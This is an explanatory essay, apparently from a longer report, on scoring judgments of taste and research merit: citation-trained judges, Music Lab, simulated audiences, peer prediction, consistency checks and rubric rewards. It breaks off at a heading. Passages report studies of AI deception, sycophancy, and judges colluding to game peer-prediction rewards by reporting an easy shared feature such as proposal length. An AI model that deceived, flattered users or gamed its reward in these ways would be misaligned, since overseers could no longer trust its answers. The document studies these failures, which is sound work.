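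In *FAME*, Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the smaller of Tong and colleagues' main judges alongside general-purpose models on papers from three fast-moving areas of computer science. They combined citations, influential citations, software popularity and online attention into one measure of impact and asked each model to rank all the papers published in a two-month window. The general-purpose models had rank correlations with measured impact below 0.25, often close to zero. Tong and colleagues' judge was steadier but fell well short of Ding and colleagues' own system, which averaged above 0.5.

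A rank correlation can be turned into an approximate score on pairs. If the scores follow bell curves with correlation *ρ*, the chance of ranking two random papers correctly is

$$P=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.25 gives 58 percent accuracy on random pairs, and 0.5 gives 67 percent. Both are far below 83 percent, largely because random pairs include many closely matched ones, which SciJudgeBench excludes by requiring minimum gaps.

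### A model that proposes ideas

Tong and colleagues also used their smaller judge to train a second model, which reads a well-cited paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper the model writes a group of *G* ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here *s* is 1 if idea *o<sub>i</sub>* beats idea *o<sub>j</sub>* and 0 if it loses. An idea that beats five of the seven others in its group gets a reward of 0.71. The reward is relative, so a dull idea can still score high if the rest of its group is worse.

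Three other language models then voted on the results, and picked the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's for 81.5 percent of 200 papers. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0 percent. Training the judge on citations therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 31.5 points above an even split. For papers published after the training period, it accounts for 12.5 of 33 points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the votes show which ideas language models predict will have impact.

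*HindSight* (2026) gets closer to a real outcome by checking whether researchers later published something similar. It matches each AI-generated idea against 27,589 papers on AI and gives it the score of its best match:

$$h=0.6\,\hat c+0.4\,v$$

where *ĉ* is the paper's citation count on a scale from 0 for the least-cited paper to 1 for the most-cited, and *v* is 1 if a top conference published it. If the most-cited paper had 5,000 citations and the least-cited none, a paper with 250 would earn 0.03 for its citations and 0.4 for its conference, so acceptance would usually count for far more than influence. An idea that matches nothing scores zero, although it may be an excellent idea that nobody else had. This is a particular problem when the aim is to find what people have overlooked.

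### What else citations measure

A paper's citations can be treated as the product of several causes, which add up once the count is put on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log c=s+q+t+f+\ell$$

Here *s* stands for the paper's age and the size of its field, *q* for the quality of the work, *t* for the popularity of its topic within the field, *f* for the fame and resources of its authors, and *ℓ* for luck. Matching two papers by category and date makes *s* nearly equal for both, so the pair's label depends on the other four terms.

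Tong and colleagues tested whether their judges depended on fame or topic. In one test, each of 541 pairs of papers was linked to a single computer science professor, which held much of the effect of fame constant. In another, the two papers in each of 245 pairs had very similar titles and abstracts, which did the same for topic. The trained judges still beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 points, so they must have learned something besides fame and topic.

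These controls apply only to the tests. The training pairs still reward a judge for spotting a fashionable topic, which it can do from an abstract. In a published example, the judge correctly preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on generating training data, on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer than data pipelines. That may be sound reasoning about topics, but it is weak evidence of which paper was better done. Ding and colleagues' system relies on topic even more. It estimates which way each topic is moving and gives high scores to papers that lie ahead in that direction. Its success suggests that a good deal of a paper's impact comes from being where its field is about to go.

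Whether noticing where a field is going counts as taste depends on the question. A researcher has good reason to notice it when trying to be useful to others, but not when judging which of two papers is more original. Ding and colleagues had three people rate 300 papers for novelty, soundness and potential impact. Citation counts correlated at 0.53 with the average rating, so they accounted for about 28 percent of its variation.

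Reviewers' scores don't predict citations well. In *APRES* (2026), predictions based on these scores had an average error of about 5.0, compared with 5.3 for guessing the average for every paper. *SciImpact* (2026) tests separately whether models can predict citations, awards, patents, media coverage and the use of code, datasets and models.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Luck is harder to examine than fame or topic, because each paper has only one history. Between October 2004 and March 2005, sociologists gave the same set of songs several histories. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes their website, Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and download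 it free.

The website assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of bands and songs. It divided the others among eight "worlds" of about 700 people, each starting with no downloads. Participants could see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, but knew nothing about the other worlds. The researchers ran the experiment twice. The songs appeared in random order in the first run, but in the second the worlds listed them by popularity, which made earlier visitors' choices easier to notice.

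A song's share of downloads in the independent group served as a measure of its appeal. Its unpredictability was the average difference between its shares in any two worlds:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\lvert m_{i,j}-m_{i,k}\rvert$$

Here *m<sub>i,j</sub>* is the share of song *i* in world *j*, and 28 is the number of pairs among eight worlds. The difference between two random halves of the independent group shows how much difference to expect from chance alone. The worlds differed more than that, and the difference was larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but the rest could have almost any result.

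Salganik and colleagues suggest that even experts who know exactly what people like cannot pick hits, because when people follow one another, part of a song's success depends on who happened to arrive first. More skill or information would not remove that part.

Later work gives a less extreme picture. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, the researchers secretly inverted the popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) split each original world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, downloads followed appeal more closely in the later half, so the crowd was partly correcting itself.

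How the songs are displayed also matters. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes a study in which a story's position on the page had twice the effect of other people's choices. It also describes a laboratory experiment that found no effect of social influence. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that social influence makes the outcome predictable if a site lists songs by quality instead of popularity, which requires knowing their quality first.

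### One history as a label

If papers resemble songs, a citation count is a noisy label for quality. Music Lab gives a rough idea of how noisy. The rank correlation between appeal and downloads was 0.66 in the later halves of the worlds that listed songs by popularity. By the formula above, a judge who knew each song's appeal perfectly would pick the more popular of two songs about 73 percent of the time. This is another noise ceiling, caused by luck as well as disagreement among people. The ceiling for SciJudgeBench must be at least 83 percent, because a judge has scored that high, and the large citation gaps between its papers leave less room for luck.

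Random noise in the labels harms training less than testing. If luck reverses a fraction *ε* of the labels at random, the average reward is 1 − *ε* for picking the better paper and *ε* for picking the worse one, so training still favours the better paper as long as *ε* is below one half. But fame and fashion bias the labels, and training on more pairs would only teach the judge to recognise them more reliably.

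### Simulated readers

Records exist only for things people have already published, and new verdicts take time. Simulated audiences could in principle give a verdict on a new headline or opening for a novel within minutes. The usual method is to write a few hundred descriptions of people, give each to a language model together with the text, ask for a reaction and count the answers. More elaborate versions simulate real people. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) describes a project in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents predicted the interviewees' answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

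*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues several ways researchers validate simulations of people. They can compare simulated and human answers on average, person by person, or by how much the answers change when an experimenter changes the message. The last comparison is the most relevant to taste, because a novelist choosing between two openings wants to know what difference the choice would make.

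Language models predict the effects of changes well in survey experiments. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026) collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 measured effects, and asked GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. The simulated effects matched the real ones about as well as pooled human forecasts did. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.85. But the model systematically exaggerated the size of the effects.

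Surveys record what people say, but readers may click on a headline they disapprove of. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested models against real clicks. Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The paper used 2,892 pairs of headlines with a statistically clear winner. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The Qwen models in the table are small models that anyone can download.

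| Predictor | Winner picked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on earlier clicks | about 75% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on earlier clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

Training on real behaviour mattered much more than model size. Adding personas to the commercial models did not close the gap. A mixture of eight personas, fitted to the data, reached 71 percent on a subset of 600 pairs. Jung and An also cite a study in which a panel of ten personas ranked headlines worse than a single prompt for a generic reader did.

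Training helped predict some behaviours more than others. On 200 new short videos, a trained model given the titles and information from the video frames correctly predicted which would get more likes per view 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for an untrained commercial model. For clicks on news stories, an untrained model given the reader's history did as well as a trained one. For the time people spent watching a video, neither did much better than chance.

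### Averaging over many worlds

Salganik and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers for eight worlds, whereas a company could run thousands of simulated worlds. Suppose an option's true appeal is *q* and each simulated world reports *q* + *b* + *e*. The error *b* comes from the simulator and is the same in every world, and *e* is luck, with standard deviation *σ*. The average over *W* worlds then has an expected squared error of

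$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{W}$$

Simulating more worlds shrinks only the second term. A single real history has no simulator error, but it depends a good deal on luck, which has standard deviation *τ*. If *b* is smaller than *τ*, a simulation with enough worlds is a better guide to appeal than the real history. For example, if *τ* is 2, *σ* is 3 and *b* is 1, the squared error is 1.9 for ten simulated worlds and 4 for the real history. If *b* is 2.5, the simulation's squared error stays above 6.25 even with a million worlds.

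The evidence on headlines suggests that *b* is often large. Headlines with question marks got fewer clicks, but the untrained Qwen model favoured them. In one test, 1.20 percent of visitors clicked on a headline about a superhero's mental illness, and only 0.27 percent clicked on a rival that ended in "What gives?" Both the untrained Qwen model and Opus 5.5 picked the rival, and ten thousand copies of either model would probably have done the same. Jung and An gave Opus 5.5 more time to reason and took a majority of five votes on each of the 600 pairs. Its accuracy rose only from 70 percent to about 73, so most of its errors were not random slips that voting could remove.

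Simulating the crowd's influence adds another source of error. Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab with 168,480 agents based on 13 models, using the titles and lyrics of 48 new AI-generated songs. When agents chose independently, two groups of 720 gave almost the same result, so running more worlds could remove little luck. When agents could see earlier recommendations, they followed one another much more than people had. Their choices moved away from the independent ranking about nine times as far as people's did when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when the order followed popularity. Their choices showed no consistent return to the more appealing songs in the later half of each world.

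More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when songs were listed by popularity, so newer models may match people better. Part of the difference could also be because the agents read lyrics while the people listened to music. But averaging over many worlds of such agents would precisely estimate how AI herds behave, and human crowds might behave differently.

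One large simulated audience is enough to measure a song's appeal if the download counts are hidden. Simulating many worlds helps show how widely the song's success could vary. A publisher might learn from a novel's opening that the book has a 10 percent chance of becoming a bestseller, a forecast that conveys uncertainty better than a single sales figure. Checking that 10 percent would take many published novels.

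The other remedy is to reduce *b* by training the simulator on real behaviour, as Jung and An did. That requires records from a similar audience. Even an accurate model of the audience would miss differences between its members. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), for instance, researchers had opposite preferences between the same pairs of proposals.

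A publisher could send each of the two openings to several thousand random subscribers and record how many finished the first chapter. A few hundred such trials with other novels might train a useful simulator. Finishing a chapter is more like watching a video to the end than clicking on a headline, and Jung and An's models did worst on watching time. But those models had only text to work from, which would probably be less of a limitation with novels because they consist entirely of text.

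## Scoring judges by mutual prediction and consistency

A publisher who tries two openings on subscribers eventually learns how many people finished the chapter, but no later event will show whether an editor was right to call one opening better. Similarly, a research group that funds the lie detector instead of the test of unwatched behaviour never learns what the test would have achieved. For judgments that no outcome can settle, economists and computer scientists have developed ways to score judges using only the judges' answers. These methods either compare different judges' answers or look for contradictions in one judge's answers.

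### Reports that predict other reports

Rewarding two judges whenever they give the same answer can reward careless judging. If nine out of ten proposals are poor, two judges who call everything poor without reading it will always agree. Peer prediction instead rewards a report only for how much it improves a forecast of another judge's report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the method to language models. A "source" gives an answer *A<sub>s</sub>* and a "target" gives an answer *A<sub>t</sub>* to the same question. An "expert", which can be a small and weak model, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after reading the source's. The source then earns

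$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t)$$

Suppose the expert gives a 50 percent chance that the target will prefer the lie detector, then raises it to 65 percent after reading that the source prefers it. If the target prefers the detector, the source earns log(0.65/0.5), or 0.26. If not, it earns log(0.35/0.5), or −0.36. If the 65 percent forecast is accurate, the source earns 0.046 on average. The lazy judges earn nothing, because the expert already knew that they would say "poor". A judge that tosses a coin also earns nothing, because its report doesn't change the forecast.

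### How a minority can win the vote

An expert can only make these forecasts if it knows roughly how the judges' opinions are related. Dražen Prelec of MIT removed this requirement in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each judge for an answer and for a prediction of how all the judges will answer. A judge *r* who gives answer *k* scores

$$u^r=\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y^r_j}{\bar x_j}$$

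Here *x̄<sub>k</sub>* is the share of judges who gave answer *k*, *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it, and *y<sup>r</sup><sub>j</sub>* is judge *r*'s own prediction for answer *j*. The first logarithm rewards an answer that is more common than the judges predicted. The sum penalises inaccurate predictions, and α sets its weight.

Suppose 100 researchers vote on which of the two safety proposals will prove more useful. Detectors are easy to picture, so 90 would vote for the detector if it were better, and 60 would vote for it even if it were worse. All of them know these figures and initially consider the two cases equally likely. Each then votes based on their own evidence. The behavioural test is in fact better, so the detector wins 60 to 40 and the majority is wrong.

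By Bayes' rule, a researcher whose evidence favours the detector gives it a 60 percent chance of being the better project (0.9/(0.9 + 0.6)) and expects it to get 78 votes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). A researcher whose evidence favours the behavioural test gives the detector a 20 percent chance and expects it to get 66 votes. The average prediction is about 73 votes for the detector and 27 for the behavioural test. The behavioural test gets 40 votes, more than predicted, so it is the "surprisingly popular" answer.

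| | Voted for the detector | Voted for the behavioural test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | 60 | 40 |
| Predicted share for the detector | 78% | 66% |
| Score for the answer | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| Score for the prediction, with α = 1 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Total | −0.28 | +0.42 |

The rule works here because nobody is sure which case is real, so every prediction falls between 60 and 90 votes. The actual vote is at one end of that range, and the correct answer gets more votes than predicted. Weighting votes by confidence is less reliable because, as Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) prove in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, two questions can produce identical votes and confidence levels but have opposite correct answers.

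Across 490 items with two possible answers, the surprisingly popular rule made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48 percent for questions about US state capitals and 14 percent for general knowledge. For other items, dermatologists assessed skin lesions, and art professionals and laypeople judged whether a work had sold for more than $30,000. An average professional had a 30 percent chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 percent of the time. The voters all know that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by calling a work expensive when about a quarter of the panel did.

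Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit. Their own study of art was about prices, which they could look up.

### What the judges must have in common, and what they must not

The researchers in the example shared a prior, agreeing beforehand on how likely each case was and how the vote would go in it. If each had imagined a different electorate, the gap between votes and predictions might have reflected only their ignorance of one another. Qiu and colleagues prove that peer prediction can tolerate different priors if there are enough judges and experts, all from the same population.

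The judges' evidence must also be independent once the truth is fixed. If the 40 dissenters had all read the same mistaken blog post, the behavioural test would have been surprisingly popular because of that mistake. And there must be many judges, because the truth serum's main guarantee holds only as the group grows very large. In a group of ten, one changed vote moves the result by ten percentage points.

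Even then, honesty is only guaranteed to be an equilibrium, meaning that a judge cannot expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. The judges might still all score higher if they all answered an easier question. Suppose they ignore merit and report which proposal is longer. If the expert sees only the reports, and either proposal is equally likely to be the longer one, one report lets it predict the next with certainty. Each judge then scores log 2, or 0.69, about fifteen times the honest average of 0.046.

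Qiu and colleagues prove that no other equilibrium gives judges a higher score than honesty. Their theorem covers judges who distort their own private answers, but not judges who switch to answering based on another feature that everyone can see. Qiu and colleagues say collusion needs further research.

The Bayesian truth serum neither rewards nor penalizes a group for this kind of coordination, since a unanimous answer that everyone predicted scores zero. With α = 1, the scores of all judges always add up to zero, so 100 honest researchers get the same total score as 100 who measure length.

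One remedy is to give judges no credit for information that an irrelevant feature already reveals. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) scores a model-written peer review by how much information it shares with another review of the same paper. The score can leave out whatever the abstract already reveals, to avoid rewarding reviews that only paraphrase the paper. Similarly, an expert who already knows the lengths of both proposals learns nothing from judges who report length, and gives them no credit. But someone has to identify length as a problem before it can be discounted, and judges might settle on a confident tone or a fashionable topic instead.

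### Catching a judge in a contradiction

A consistency check needs only one judge. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes the general method. The tester finds several inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and checks whether the model's answers are related in the same way.

The simplest check is to swap the order of the options. If a judge model prefers whichever comes first, the weather opening or the quarrel, then the order decided at least one of its verdicts. Tong and colleagues included this check when they tested their citation judge.

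Another check looks for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites studies that found both cycles and sensitivity to order in judge models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends tournaments, so that an option's rank does not depend on comparison with a single rival. A judge should be tested for cycles on many groups of three options. Two of the eight possible sets of verdicts on each group are cycles, so a judge that chose by tossing coins would avoid a cycle three times in four. Twenty proposals contain 1,140 groups of three, and coin tosses would produce cycles in about 285 of them.

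Asking a judge logically related questions can reveal errors in its forecasts. Suppose a judge gives a 70 percent chance that the lie detector will work and, when asked separately, a 50 percent chance that it won't. The correct probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so the judge's two answers are off by a combined total of at least 20 points, and nobody has to build the detector to find this out.

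Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A judge who answers 70 percent to a question and 30 percent to its opposite is consistent even if the correct answer to the first is 10 percent. A judge who always prefers the longer proposal, or who reverses every correct preference, gives the same verdict whichever proposal comes first and never produces a cycle.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues measured this in people as part of a study of language models, described below. Five annotators read pairs of blog posts and guessed which post a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60 percent accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) cites a similar result for models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models that gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a question were hardly more accurate,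 if at all.

In matters of taste, a contradiction may not be an error. An editor might prefer one opening to a second for its dialogue, the second to a third for its pace, and the third to the first for its restraint. Strategies in a game can beat one another in the same kind of cycle. A cycle shows that the verdicts don't follow from a single ranking, which is a serious fault in a training score, but it doesn't show which verdict to change.

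### Training without an answer key

Peer prediction has worked as a training signal on factual questions. Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 domains and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Four copies of an eight-billion-parameter model answered each question, one of which was told to deceive. The expert was a 135-million-parameter model. The researchers first damaged the larger model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a seven-billion-parameter judge model which answers were good.

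The expert could be so small because it only had to judge how well one answer predicted another, which didn't require knowing the correct answer. In a separate test, judge models did worse than guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. But in the training experiment, three of the four copies were honest, so deceptive answers were scored mostly on how well they predicted honest ones. A group whose members all shared a false belief would be a harder test.

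In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum as a reward to train a three-billion-parameter model. They asked the model true-or-false questions after a user had stated an opinion, and sampled 64 responses to each question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". The user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23 percent of test questions before training and 4 percent afterwards. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent.

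Without a user's opinion in the prompt, accuracy fell by two points, which is no real change on 100 test questions. The reward taught the model to report what it already believed but taught it no facts. Mytsyk and colleagues make the same point about the theory, in which the score depends on the model's beliefs rather than on the correct answer. If the model reported the opposite of its belief in every response, the scores would be the same.

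The method made little difference to three of the four other models they trained. Conventional training on correct answers did slightly better with about an eightieth of the computation. When they left out the reward for accurate predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. A version of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee, which holds for groups as small as three, brought no significant improvement. They did only one training run for each method, so the results aren't conclusive, but the proofs did not predict well which methods worked.

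### Training on internal coherence

A different approach looks for the set of answers that hangs together best. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call theirs internal coherence maximisation. It gives a whole set *D* of questions *x<sub>i</sub>* and proposed labels *y<sub>i</sub>* the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

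The sum measures how well a pretrained language model can predict each label from all the others. *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled correct. The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples and adds others one at a time. It gives each new example the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and then repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

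| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on coherent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Checking mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Guessing which blogger is a man | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% |

The reference labels for the first three tasks were the correct answers. For the last task, they were single annotators' opinions, and the test used the majority opinion of four people as the correct answer.

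Wen, Ankner and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies in this way with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used the labels to train a reward model and then an assistant. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they are not an independent measure of quality.

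The method depends on what the model has already learned. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which training on coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produces the correct answers. Coherence can then bring out knowledge that ordinary prompting misses. But if the pretrained model has a mistaken idea of good research, the most coherent labels may clearly reflect that idea.

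Even when the model has the right concept, the search may find a different one. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used political statements that had one label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most of the methods tested picked up political leaning even when the prompt asked about correctness. With online comments, the methods tended to pick up toxicity when the prompt asked about something else. Judges who agree to report length create a similar problem, but here no agreement was needed. Combining several methods helped only partly.

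Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the value statements. None of the methods did this reliably, so a high score from such a method does not show that a question had an answer.

### From hidden facts to taste

Most of these experiments used factual questions whose answers the researchers had hidden. This was a sensible way to test the methods, but it provides little evidence about questions that have no answer. The helpfulness task is closer to a matter of taste, because its standard is the opinion of a small group of people. A pretrained model was trained on a great deal of text about what people find helpful, so coherence could plausibly also elicit a conventional standard for the openings of novels.

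Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested personal liking with a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs in which only one poem mentioned it, and asked which poem was better. The coherent labels did no better than guessing. Nothing in the poems could have revealed the preference, so a larger search would not have found it.

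No similar result is available for research taste. An easy first test would be to label the 92 pairs in the safety researchers' TASTE benchmark by coherence and compare the labels with the researchers' choices. Agreement well above the best model's 60 percent would suggest that models contain more information about the expert standard than their direct answers reflect.

### Whether copies count as witnesses

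Thousands of agents would make consistency checks much more thorough. Comparing every pair among 20 proposals, in both orders and in ten different wordings, takes 3,800 verdicts. That is tedious for a panel of people but easy for agents working in parallel, and every contradiction they find is information about the judge.

Methods that compare judges need separate evidence, which copies of one model don't supply. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated quantities that they could not look up. Repeated answers from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average, but the average was often wrong, and adding more copies would not correct that error.

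Different models tended to make similar errors, which limited the benefit of pooling them. The average errors of two models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with the influence of extreme cases reduced. If their errors had been independent, pooling 14 or 15 models would have cut the typical error almost fourfold. On three of the four sets of questions, pooling cut it by 4 percent or less.

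Models also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three commercial models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, versus 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Models can also agree widely on open questions. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared the one-word answers of 105 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 15 least conventional, yet only 1 percent of its answers were unique.

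Shared errors can make a group less accurate than its best member. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 91 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). For 98 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling across five benchmarks, even with 25 times the compute of a single answer.

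However, there is some evidence that different models' judgments are partly independent, at least where a correct chain of reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes can lead to many. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among candidate answers in mathematics and science. On one set of contest problems, this was right 17 percentage points more often than taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by a single model. On harder science questions, the gain was about 4 points.

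The truth serum has a further problem when the judges are copies of one model. In the example, the 40 dissenting researchers had evidence that the others lacked. If 1,000 copies of a model read the same two proposals and 400 prefer the behavioural test, those 400 have the same information as the other 600. Their answers differ only because of randomness in how the model generates text, so a surprisingly popular answer would not reveal hidden expertise.

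Copies of a model could become partly independent sources by doing different work. One agent might train a small lie detector, another might read reports of failed detectors, and a third might interview researchers who have used one. Each would know something the others didn't, and one agent's report could help predict another's because both had learned about the same detector. The search would add evidence as well as opinions, but the agents would still share the model's biases.

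## Rubrics, AI judges and debate

After agents have gathered evidence on two proposals, compute can also help weigh it. A judge model can score each option against a list of criteria or compare it with hundreds of others, or two models can debate the options before a judge. None of these methods tries the options out, so they help only if examining the same material more closely leads to a better judgment.

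### An opening paragraph as a checklist

A rubric replaces one vague question, such as whether an opening is good, with several narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into training rewards. For each prompt, a language model writes 7 to 20 items and labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). A judge model then marks every item *c<sub>j</sub>* as 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. With *w<sub>j</sub>* as the weight of item *j*, the reward is

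$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the response avoids the mistake. A mathematics problem with an answer key is a special case in which the rubric has one item.

An invented rubric for the novel's two openings might look like this:

| Item | Label and weight | Weather | Quarrel |
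|---|---|---|---|
| Introduces a particular character | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Raises a question about what happens next | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Contains a specific sensory detail | Important, 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Makes clear where the scene takes place | Optional, 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids stock phrases | Pitfall, 0.9 | Yes | No |

The quarrel opening beats the weather opening by 2.3/3.9 to 1.9/3.9, or 0.59 to 0.49. But if an editor thinks an opening needn't raise a question and relabels that item as optional, the weather opening wins by 0.59 to 0.50. Two editors could agree on all ten marks and still disagree about which opening is better because they weight the items differently.

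A weighted sum also treats each item separately, so it could penalise a stock phrase that might be the best thing in the quarrel if a pompous uncle says it. Gunjal and colleagues tried a looser method, in which the judge model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than the fixed sum. The judge could consider how the criteria combine, but its single score brings back some of the unexplained judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

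Rubrics can leave room for different styles. *Writer-R1* (2026) builds a new rubric for each writing task, describing what earns each range of scores. It separates required properties from optional stylistic choices, so very different texts can meet the same requirements. The writing model receives the rubric before it starts.

### Results of training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring rubrics by physicians. They compared several sources of reward:

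| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge model's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric alone added about eight points, and basing it on a reference answer added another four. A novel's opening has no reference answer, so only the eight-point gain is relevant to it. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which somewhat favours rubric training. On a multiple-choice science test, which isn't scored with rubrics, rubric training beat direct scoring by up to 7 percent in relative terms. A single generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

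Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) applied rubrics to short stories. Their four-billion-parameter model writes eight stories for each prompt. A frozen copy of the untrained model then compares every pair of stories on one criterion at a time, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The method needs no human labels and no stronger model.

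A model can improve by training on its own verdicts if it recognises a good story more reliably than it writes one. Motwani and colleagues tested this by having the model, before this training, write several stories and choose the best. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen stories higher than single attempts, by a margin that grew with the number of stories. This is search with the model's own judgment as the score, and the training carries part of the gain over to the model's first drafts.

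Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons and preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5 percent of the time. All three agreed on 70.8 percent of comparisons, so any two agreed on about 81 percent on average. The professional designers in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark agreed on only about 58 percent of pairs, but the designers' task may have been harder, since the annotators were comparing a small model's work before and after training. Training improved the stories less than using a larger model did. The trained model won 40 percent of comparisons with an untrained model twice its size, and 28 percent with one more than three times its size.

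### Where the items fall short

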